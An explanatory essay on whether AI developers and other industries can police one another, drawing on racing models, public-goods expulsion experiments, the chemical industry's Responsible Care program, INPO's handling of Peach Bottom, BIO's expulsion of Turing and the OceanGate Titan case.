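Whether the firms hold back depends on what each expects of the other. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing can't last as an equilibrium, and at intermediate levels either racing or restraint can. The sanction in this model is the threat that the rival will start racing too. It works better than copying does in Han and colleagues' model because the race has no finish line and both firms fear the same disaster. But carrying out the threat makes that disaster more likely.

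Secrecy weakens the threat because a firm that can develop a model internally for some months before a rival sees it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. This makes cheating more attractive. To counter this, the most useful thing a competitor could disclose is how capable its unreleased models are.

Shared danger does not always stop rivals from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and racing is the only rational strategy even when the catastrophe could destroy everyone. Well-designed legal liability deters unsafe deployment in that model, but imposing it is a job for courts and legislators more than for competitors.

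Publicity works better when a company depends on its customers' trust rather than on winning a distant prize. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who decide whether to adopt a product after reading about its maker. Suppose that every user follows a source that is right 90 percent of the time, an adoption is worth 10 to the developer, and safety costs 4. A safe developer earns 9 − 4 = 5 on average, and an unsafe one earns 1. If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, the safe developer earns 2 and the unsafe one earns 4. So criticism rewards safe developers only if it is accurate enough and users think it is worth the effort to read.

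### Voting members out

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let students at Brown University throw one another out of a group. In each of 15 periods, 16 students received 10 experimental dollars each and decided how much to put into a common account. Every dollar in the account paid each member 20 cents, so it was worth $3.20 to the group but only 20 cents to the student who gave it. Without expulsion, students gave 67 percent of their money in the first period, 31 percent in the third and 8 percent in the last.

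In the other version, members saw a list of everyone's contributions after each period except the last, and could vote to expel anyone on it. Expulsion required votes from at least half the group. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, about one real cent. Expelled students spent the rest of the game in a second group, where they received $5 per period instead of $10 and had no vote.

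When expulsion was allowed, students who had already played without it gave 83 percent in the first period and nearly 98 percent by the twelfth. These groups expelled 4.5 members on average. Groups playing the expulsion game for the second time expelled only 1.25, and for four periods every remaining member gave everything. Every expelled student was the lowest contributor or the next lowest. Most had been giving something, just over $6 on average, and the group lost that money when it expelled them.

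Expelled students earned far less than the others, and most soon stopped contributing. They had little reason to continue, because in a second group of four, each dollar put in the common account returned only 80 cents in total. But average earnings, including those of the expelled students, were higher with expulsion than without it.

Much of the effect on contributions came from warnings. Members could see how many expulsion votes they had received, and those who received some but stayed in the group usually gave more in the next period. In the final period, when no vote would follow, contributions collapsed. Cinyabuguma and colleagues take this as a sign that fear of expulsion had kept contributions high and left little room for trust to develop. If an AI developer believes it is about to win a decisive lead, the threat of losing its competitors' goodwill next year may be similarly weak.

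### Punishing the cooperators

The Brown students mostly punished the right people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that people don't always do this. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a similar game in groups of four. Members could punish one another without a vote, by paying one token to take three from someone else.

Students in Muscat and Athens often punished people who had given as much as they had or more, which students in Boston and Melbourne rarely did. Average contributions ranged from 90 percent in Boston to 29 percent in Athens, and in five of the 16 cities the chance to punish made no significant difference to cooperation. Revenge is a likely reason students punished cooperators. Those who had been punished in one period were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, even though they didn't know who had punished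 them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people resent a generous person for making them look bad.

A voting rule gives cooperative members some protection from expulsion. A few of the Brown students voted to expel high contributors, but they could not do it without half the group. Industry associations can use the same rule to protect a careful firm from one vindictive competitor, though it won't help if most members are lax and the careful firm is embarrassing them.

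Punishment of cooperators was less common in countries where the rule of law was strong and people strongly disapproved of things like tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work better alongside effective legal institutions than as a replacement for them. The participants were students in 16 cities, so the results provide little direct evidence about companies, but they count against the idea that competitors can best police each other where the law is absent.

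### What an excluded AI company can still do

Everyone in the expulsion game could see exactly how much each member gave, but no such number exists for safety work at an AI company. Competitors can test the models a firm releases and read the documents it publishes, but they generally can't see what it is training or which warnings its managers have ignored. They could easily expel a firm with poor paperwork and keep a more reckless one that documents its work better.

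Expulsion also halved the students' income and cut them off from the common account. An AI company's rivals seldom control anything so valuable to it. A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose shared warnings about security flaws and jailbreaks, but it would keep its staff, chips, investors and customers, and could still use published research and open-weight models. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that expulsion can't work for something like clean air, which outsiders also breathe. An industry's good reputation is partly like this, because a shunned firm may still share in it.

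The students in the second group couldn't take any money from the first, but a shunned AI company can still build a dangerous model, and an accident with it could hurt the company's former partners and everyone else. Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident. If exclusion makes it reform, the chance falls to 4 percent. If it doesn't reform, isolation makes it more dangerous and the chance rises to 12 percent. Exclusion then reduces the risk only if the company is more than 25 percent likely to reform, and incumbents who profit from its absence may not check carefully whether it is.

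Exclusion may still work by making a firm slower or smaller, since a firm that can't get enough computing power to train a dangerous model is safer whatever its attitude. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this, because safety research keeps advancing while the firms wait. But the risk in their model depends only on the more capable of the two firms, so slowing the one behind doesn't reduce the risk unless it was about to take the lead. That assumption seems reasonable for dangers that only the most advanced model poses, but less so for ordinary carelessness, such as releasing a weaker model without proper safeguards.

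If the incumbents can't slow the firm, they can only threaten to exclude it, and they can carry out that threat only once. A developer that hopes to be readmitted has a reason to improve if someone tells it what it must do. The Brown students who were expelled could not return to the first group, and most of them were soon giving nothing.

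## Did the chemical industry's Responsible Care program discipline its worst performers?

Chemical companies have tried to police one another on a much larger scale than the students at Brown did. The industry's trade associations run Responsible Care, a program of rules on safety, pollution and dealings with neighbors. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of it. The American version is especially useful to study because a public register records how much toxic material each plant releases. The American program also relied on peer pressure for more than a decade and expelled no members.

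### A response to Bhopal

The program began in Canada, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) in *Responsible Care*. In the early 1980s Dow Canada polled people who lived at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometers had opinions about Dow itself, but those farther away judged it by the industry, so most of the public gave Dow no credit for running its plants carefully.

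In 1979, the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. A dozen members signed it in 1983. When the association asked the others to sign, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as a legal standard after an accident. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the association made the commitment a condition of membership. It later wrote six codes of practice with 152 requirements, covering a chemical's life from research to disposal, and gave new members three years to meet them all.

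The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

The American codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for ongoing reductions in waste without specifying how large they should be. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

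### Peer pressure without penalties

Each American member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. At first, only the consultant who added up the totals saw individual companies' results, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently broke the codes, but it says it never expelled one.

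The association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems, and it counted on chief executives being embarrassed in front of their peers if their companies lagged. The Canadian association organized this more tightly. Its members' chief executives met in regional groups every quarter to report progress and offer help, and large companies taught smaller ones how to control emissions. By the late 1990s, only two companies had left the Canadian association over the program. The association had asked one to leave because it wasn't doing the required public outreach, and the other left because it disagreed with the program's advertising.

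The American association gradually put more pressure on its members. In 1996 it gave them until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and it began naming the laggards to a committee of its board. Board members and staff then urged these companies to do more. Some of the companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and to share the ranking with them but not with the public.

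The program's trade associations had sensible reasons not to expel anyone. They depended on members' fees, and expelling a company would end the other members' influence over it without protecting them from its accidents. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian officials recognized this dilemma but also saw that keeping a lawbreaker could ruin the program's credibility. Lenox suggests that large companies such as Dow and DuPont tolerated laggards because the program would probably have collapsed without them.

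Leniency would matter less if outsiders could see which members were falling short. The industry's slogan was "Don't trust us, track us". In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization, tested this by calling 192 participating plants and asking nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and about one plant in ten answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

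### Members and nonmembers compared

King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure was enough, using records from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 American chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The records came from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected plants' own reports of their emissions since 1987. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, based on how large a spill must be before the government requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol.

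They then predicted how much each plant would emit in a given year from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, and one that emitted less counted as clean. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. With this method, a company doesn't rate as dirtier just because it is big or makes something that is hard to make cleanly.

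Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and to work in dirtier lines of business.

King and Lenox see this as adverse selection, which can arise even if every company behaves sensibly. Suppose that membership costs 5 and protects a company from critics. That protection is worth 10 to a dirty company but only 4 to a clean one, which has few critics, so only the dirty company joins. Now suppose the program makes dirty members either spend 8 on cleaning up or leave. The dirty company would lose 3 by joining and cleaning up, so it stays out. Once outsiders learn that members are clean, membership might be worth 7 to the clean company, which would then join.

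The evidence that Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies is suggestive but not conclusive. The industry's trade association was founded in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. Most of its 1990 members had presumably joined for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, so their poor record doesn't show that the program attracted them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out. However, the companies that left were also dirtier than nonmembers, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

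The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, but members deserve little of the credit. After 1989, nonmembers' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. Compared with similar plants, members also improved more slowly than nonmembers.

This second difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, a method that relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

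King and Lenox suggest that the program may even have had more effect on nonmembers, by drawing critics' attention to them. A simpler explanation is that the new emissions register may have put pressure on every plant, whether or not its owner was a member. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier. Their main models explained less than 7 percent of the variation in yearly improvement, because emissions often drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay level for years.

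### Allowing for who chose to join

Slow progress among members doesn't prove that membership slowed them down. The program would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found it hard to reduce pollution and wanted help, and better than it was if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway and wanted the credit.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize King and Lenox's simpler comparison for not dealing with this problem. They also distrust the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

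In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They needed an instrumental variable, which is something that would make a company more likely to join Responsible Care but have no other effect on the plant they were studying. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants.

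Suppose regulators are pressing Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now takes less extra work, because Dow has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana is in the program too, although the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect emissions in Louisiana. So if plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more when their sister plants are under pressure, the program is a likely cause. This method can't work for companies with only one plant. In their full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used how common membership was in a plant's branch of the industry, and whether its owner had belonged to the association before the program existed.

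The study found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants owned by nonmembers. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The method assumes that plants with the same owner don't affect one another. The program would look better than it was if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and copied it in Louisiana, and worse if Dow spent its whole pollution budget in New Jersey and neglected Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for such problems, but these tests can't rule them all out. In their early draft, which covered fewer plants, members' air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher in some versions of the analysis and not reliably different in the others. The size of the increase is therefore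 uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published study found that the program reduced pollution on average.

Joining an environmental program could make a company pollute more because, King and Lenox argue, membership works like insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can say that it was following accepted industry practice, and critics who trust the program may leave its members alone. Members therefore have less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

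Government inspectors seem to have scrutinized members less. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections than nonmembers, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are a good measure of trust because a plant's current performance doesn't trigger them. The drop wasn't large enough to lower a member's overall chance of being inspected.

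### Share prices and accidents

Responsible Care did more to help the industry's reputation than to discipline its worst performers. Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. The harm to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began, particularly when the accident was at a participating company.

Some of this might have happened anyway as memories of Bhopal faded. But fading memories should have softened the reaction to accidents at nonmembers too, so the difference between members' and nonmembers' accidents is better evidence for the program than the change over time. Companies that had not joined also benefited, since their shares fell less when a member had an accident.

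Perhaps investors were right to worry less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 percent, from about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants to about 1.3. They again used an instrumental variable, this time regulatory pressure on a company over its pollution, which might lead it to join but shouldn't affect accidents at a particular plant. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They estimate that even this smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

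| Outcome | What researchers found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other companies' share prices from an accident | Fell after the program began, particularly for accidents at members | Barnett and King |
| Planned government inspections | Fewer for members, and possibly more lenient | Li and Khanna |
| Accidents, 1988–2001 | 69.3 percent less likely at members' plants, with a much smaller reduction by a second method | Finger and Gamper-Rabindran |
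| Toxic emissions, 1987–1996 | Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and probably more slowly | King and Lenox |
| Toxic emissions, 1988–2001 | Up 15.9 percent at members' plants relative to comparable plants | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger |

So the program probably made accidents less likely at members' plants, but it did nothing to reduce their routine pollution. This makes sense if companies were mainly protecting themselves. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment, may kill its workers and brings it bad publicity. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, argued that chemical disasters are so visible, and so easy to trace to a particular company, that large firms usually can't improve their image without improving their conduct. Routine emissions attract far less attention, and much of the harm is done to other people.

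The safety benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program worked only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Associations that expelled members

Chemical distributors were much stricter with one another than manufacturers were. The National Association of Chemical Distributors started a program in 1991. Nash reports that the association suspended several companies for missing a 1992 deadline to assess themselves, and that all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and it ended the memberships of nine more companies that refused them. Nash also lists the forest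 and paper industry's program among those that used expulsion.

All twelve of these distributors lost their membership for refusing an inspection. A company that failed an inspection had a year to correct the problems and had to pay for a second audit. By April 2000 the auditors had carried out more than 120 inspections and found three companies that needed a second one. The association was lenient toward companies with poor systems but strict about requiring inspections. This is probably the right priority, since an association can't help or punish bad performers until it identifies them. But the association refused to name the companies it had removed, which made it harder for customers to avoid them.

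In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash examined whether such penalties keep poor performers from joining. They compared four trade-association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one program, while cleaner firms tended to join another. According to Lenox, the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the less successful programs did not.

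Lenox presents the link between expulsion and membership as speculation, and four programs are too few to establish it. The programs also differed in other ways. For example, the textile industry's program was optional, and its members tended to supply brands with their own codes of conduct, such as The Gap and Levi's. A program that helps its members win such customers could attract cleaner companies without expelling anyone.

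Customers and suppliers also mattered to the distributors. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and distributors were tired of a different audit for every supplier and wanted a single one that all suppliers would accept. All 16 mid-sized Responsible Care companies that researchers interviewed in 1995 had set up audits of their carriers, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short.

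Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. A company can stop buying from a distributor without waiting for its competitors to agree. The distributor then loses a customer, but a manufacturer expelled from the American association would have kept its customers.

### Outside certification

The American association's best reply to its critics was its 2002 decision to require every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. The rule took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data stop in 2001, before that decision, and their warning is about programs without independent audits.

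The association had offered a voluntary review since the mid-1990s, and about half its members had undergone one by July 2000. The review teams included industry managers and at least one person from the local community, and each company decided who could see its report. Independent certification was more demanding, but it doesn't seem to have changed the results much.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at nonmembers' plants over the same years, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule. Third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of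 third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

Certification may still have had a benefit too small to detect in these results. Li and colleagues also note in their 2014 draft that by 2002 government regulation had caught up with the program's requirements, so the law required members and nonmembers to do many of the same things.

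But this kind of certification has a more basic weakness. Auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and working toward them. They don't require its emissions to fall by any particular amount, so even an auditor with no ties to the industry could honestly certify a company whose pollution was rising.

In 2014, the rules required members to renew their certification every three years. Members could choose between Responsible Care's own management standard and a version combined with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association had approved new codes on product and process safety in 2012.

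### Restraint or reputation management?

The fall in accidents is the best evidence that the program changed conduct that affects risk. Members of the Canadian association also cut their emissions by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, but Moffet and colleagues attribute the cuts partly to mandatory reporting, a government-sponsored voluntary program and legal limits on some chemicals. The members accounted for more than 90 percent of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were few nonmembers to compare them with.

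To their credit, the companies that led the program were bound by the same codes as the other members. But every American member set its own targets and, until certification, could assess its own performance. The associations also used the program to argue for lighter regulation. In the 1980s the Canadian association and its members lobbied against some of the stronger powers the federal government sought over toxic substances. In 1993 a senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency complained that the American association's policy positions sometimes seemed inconsistent with Responsible Care.

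Taking part cost companies money. The Canadian association doubled its membership fees, and its members also had to train staff, collect data and consult their neighbors. Some Canadian companies reluctantly gave up sales to customers who didn't meet the program's standards. But many members also spent less on waste disposal and workers' compensation, and at least one reported that its banks had lowered its interest rate.

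The program performed worst at treating members and outsiders equally. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member of the Canadian association, received the largest penalty ever imposed under the country's federal environmental law. Under the association's policy, such a violation raised a "red flag" but did not automatically lead to a company losing its certification. In the United States, manufacturers inspected their distributors and dropped some of them, but the manufacturers' association says it expelled none of its own members.

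## When have other industries expelled or disciplined a firm, and what changed?

Unlike the American manufacturers behind Responsible Care, the nuclear power, medicines and deep-sea submersible industries each acted against one of their own firms, with very different results.

### Nuclear power: Philadelphia Electric

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's reactors. Each utility stood to lose heavily from an accident at another's plant, and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO cannot license reactors or order them to shut down. Those powers belong to a separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

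A letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, describes how the institute dealt with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO's inspectors watched the plant's staff at work and compared what they saw with written performance objectives. They presented their findings to the utility's chief executive at an "exit meeting", and INPO then rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO scheduled the next inspection early for plants with poor ratings and visited them in between to check on progress.

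The ratings could also affect a utility's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited asked Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send the insurer every inspection report on the company's reactors, and Philadelphia Electric agreed in 1984. The insurer, which had its own money at stake, would therefore learn of any bad inspection.

In December 1984, INPO found that Peach Bottom was declining. A year later it gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it. In April 1986, Pate met privately with the two top executives. The NRC made similar criticisms that June, and its chairman met privately with Everett in November. By then INPO had seen some improvement and raised the rating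 to 4.

None of this stopped operators from sleeping on duty. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control room more professional. The engineers complained to the company's management about the operators' behavior, without result, and then went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Staff later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

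INPO had correctly identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings had failed, and so had the regulator's.

INPO became more useful once the plant was closed. The NRC had to decide whether the plant could reopen, while INPO concentrated on who was responsible. Philadelphia Electric had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager, but nobody at headquarters. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last because headquarters had not changed. The NRC was coming to a similar view, and at a public meeting in September it rejected the company's argument that the trouble was mostly confined to the plant.

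INPO inspected again that month and put Peach Bottom back in the lowest category. When its team presented more criticism in October, Everett asked, in effect, whether they realized the company had just reorganized.

In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board, calling the situation at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and saying that the company had made scapegoats of its operators. He argued that reorganizing the same managers would achieve little and that bringing in one senior outsider would not be enough. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the NRC and the other utilities that owned shares of Peach Bottom, which were also INPO members.

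Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, writing that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Everett signed Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) as chief executive in February, but a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette had replaced him by August. In April the company sent the NRC a much fuller plan, with new managers and a reorganized headquarters. The NRC wrote that this had taken "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other outside organizations. The company later told the NRC that headquarters had also needed a change of culture, although it hadn't recognized this at first.

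The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then, the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

The timing suggests that Pate's letter hastened Austin's departure and perhaps Everett's. But the company was losing roughly $10 million for every month the plant stood idle, and only the NRC could let it restart. The NRC also took INPO's concerns into account when it reviewed the restart plan, so the company could no longer ignore INPO. Before the shutdown, INPO had been inspecting the same plant, sending reports to the same insurer and making much the same diagnosis, with little effect.

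Some of the changes also came before the letter or had little to do with it. By the end of January 1988, the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organization, put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear program in charge of the site and trained new shift teams.

INPO's handling of Philadelphia Electric still looks fairly good. New managers and operators clearly affect the risk of an accident, and the utilities behind INPO had agreed to the same inspections. They also had little to gain commercially from the company's disgrace, because American utilities in the 1980s mostly sold power in separate territories.

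### Medicines: Turing Pharmaceuticals

Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can cause brain damage or death in people with weakened immune systems. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals, a small company run by Martin Shkreli, bought the American rights to the drug. Within days Turing raised the list price from $17.50 a tablet to $750, as Godfrey and Papagiannopoulos (2022) recount in *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli*. No other company had approval to sell the drug's active ingredient in the United States.

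The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association, cancelled Turing's membership that September and returned its dues. BIO said that the company and its leaders did not reflect BIO's "commitment to innovation and values", and that Turing did not meet its eligibility criteria, according to FierceBiotech's *BIO boots Martin Shkreli's Turing out after pricing controversy erupts*. PhRMA, the main lobbying group for large drug companies, said on Twitter that Turing did not represent its members' values. Turing was not a PhRMA member, according to Associations Now's *Drug Industry Groups Cut Ties With Controversial Turing Pharmaceuticals* (2015), so PhRMA could not expel it.

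Individual executives were more cautious. Xconomy's *Biopharma CEOs, VCs, and Hedge Fund Managers* reported that most of those in biotechnology declined to condemn Turing in public, and suggested that they were wary of being the first to criticize it.

Shkreli replied that he hadn't known Turing belonged to BIO, and he called both associations hypocrites, as MedCity News' *Martin Shkreli* reported. He was not impartial, but Turing doesn't appear to have lost anything, since it could still make Daraprim, sell it and set the price.

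Shkreli promised to lower the price but didn't say by how much. The expulsion can't have caused the promise, because he made it a few days before BIO acted, according to pharmaphorum's *Turing ejected from BIO as Daraprim outrage gains momentum*. Even after discounts and rebates, the average price from 2016 to 2019 was $228 to $305 a tablet, 13 to 17 times the old list price. American drug companies routinely give discounts and rebates, so the gap between those figures and $750 doesn't show that criticism worked.

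Daraprim's price stayed high because Turing, later renamed Vyera, was much better at shutting out competitors than the trade associations were at punishing it. A company must test a generic drug against the original before selling it, so it needs to buy some of the original. Turing stopped selling Daraprim through ordinary pharmacies and limited how many bottles a customer could buy. When some bottles seemed likely to reach a firm that supplied samples for such tests, a Turing executive met a pharmacy owner in a parking lot and bought them back at twice the price.

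Turing also signed exclusive contracts with the two most important makers of the active ingredient. It promised one of them, RL Fine, at least $3 million in royalties and another $1 million toward regulatory paperwork that RL Fine never started. RL Fine then stopped supplying two of Turing's would-be competitors. No generic version reached the American market until 2020.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven states sued Vyera and Shkreli in January 2020. Vyera settled before the trial and agreed to sell Daraprim to potential generic competitors at the list price. In January 2022 Judge Denise Cote found that Shkreli had run an illegal scheme to protect a monopoly. The FTC reports that she banned him from the pharmaceutical industry for life and held him liable for $64.6 million, and that an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2024. In October 2026 the agency and the states asked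 a judge to hold Shkreli in contempt for allegedly violating the ban repeatedly (FTC, 2026).

The court punished Shkreli for the contracts that stopped anyone else from undercutting Turing's $750 price, not for the price itself. BIO could not impose such a penalty because, unlike FINRA, the securities industry's official self-regulator, it can't bar anyone from the trade.

PhRMA changed its membership rules in May 2017 to require each member to spend at least $200 million a year, and at least 10 percent of its sales, on research and development, both averaged over three years. It also abolished its "associate" category. Fifteen associates and seven full members lost their membership, according to Drug Discovery and Development, though they could reapply once they qualified. They made up about a third of the membership, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *PhRMA tightens its membership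 criteria, losing a third*. PhRMA presumably lost some dues as well.

But the rule was about research spending and put no limit on prices. A company with $5 billion in sales could raise the price of an old drug fortyfold and remain a member if it spent a tenth of its sales on research. A company with $500 million in sales would have to spend 40 percent on research to qualify, even if its prices were modest. PhRMA didn't have to expel Marathon, which had provoked Congress by charging $89,000 a year for a drug for a rare childhood disease. Marathon had resigned the month before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pharma’s main lobbying group to kick out members that skimp on research*.

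BIO looks more selective. Six of the seven full members that PhRMA dropped belonged to BIO, according to BioCentury's *PhRMA revises eligibility criteria, cutting membership*. One was Mallinckrodt, which had just settled an FTC case over Acthar, a treatment for infant seizures. Acthar's price had risen from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000, mostly under a previous owner. That increase was far larger than Daraprim's, yet Mallinckrodt was still a BIO member. Turing was small, new and run by a man who was already widely disliked, so BIO could easily do without it.

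### Deep-sea submersibles: OceanGate

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, wanted to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon fiber hull. Builders of deep-diving passenger vessels normally used better-understood materials and had each vessel certified by a classification society, a private organization that checks design and construction against published standards. OceanGate never had its submersible, the Titan, certified.

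The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how other specialists responded to OceanGate. Some objected to the hull when the company presented its plans at a 2017 meeting of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body. At a conference in February 2018, a group of them discussed options ranging from legal action to voicing their concerns, and decided to send a letter to OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The letter warned that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and urged him to follow established practice. The evidence list on the Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* page dates the letter March 27, 2018. The Coast Guard says more than 20 people signed it, while ABC 17 News reports that the letter's author, Will Kohnen, wrote on behalf of about 40.

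The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter because its board decided that such a letter fell outside the society's by-laws. Rush received only a draft. He called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the association. The chairman told him that he couldn't leave because he had never paid to join, and said, "You belong to the community."

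His answer was gracious, but it also shows how little the letter's signers could threaten him with. They couldn't expel him because he wasn't a member, and they had no right to inspect his vessel.

OceanGate did lower the Titan to 4,000 meters without a crew that June, though it may have planned this before the letter arrived. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined a test dive and heard noises like gunshots from the hull. He emailed Rush to warn him that part of the hull might be breaking down. The next month an OceanGate pilot found a crack. The company told customers it had cancelled that summer's expedition because its support ship had withdrawn, and didn't mention the crack.

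OceanGate then built a second carbon-fiber hull. It made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before the company took passengers to the Titanic at 3,840 meters. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded and killed Rush and the four people with him.

Rush had also ignored people with more access than the letter's signers. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations gave Rush a report on 26 components that needed attention, and OceanGate fired the director within a week. The director complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation claims. An OSHA investigator with a heavy backlog never began the investigation, and his email to the Coast Guard didn't reach its recipient. OceanGate sued the former director, who eventually gave up. The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity, since an early inquiry might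 have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon the Titanic dives.

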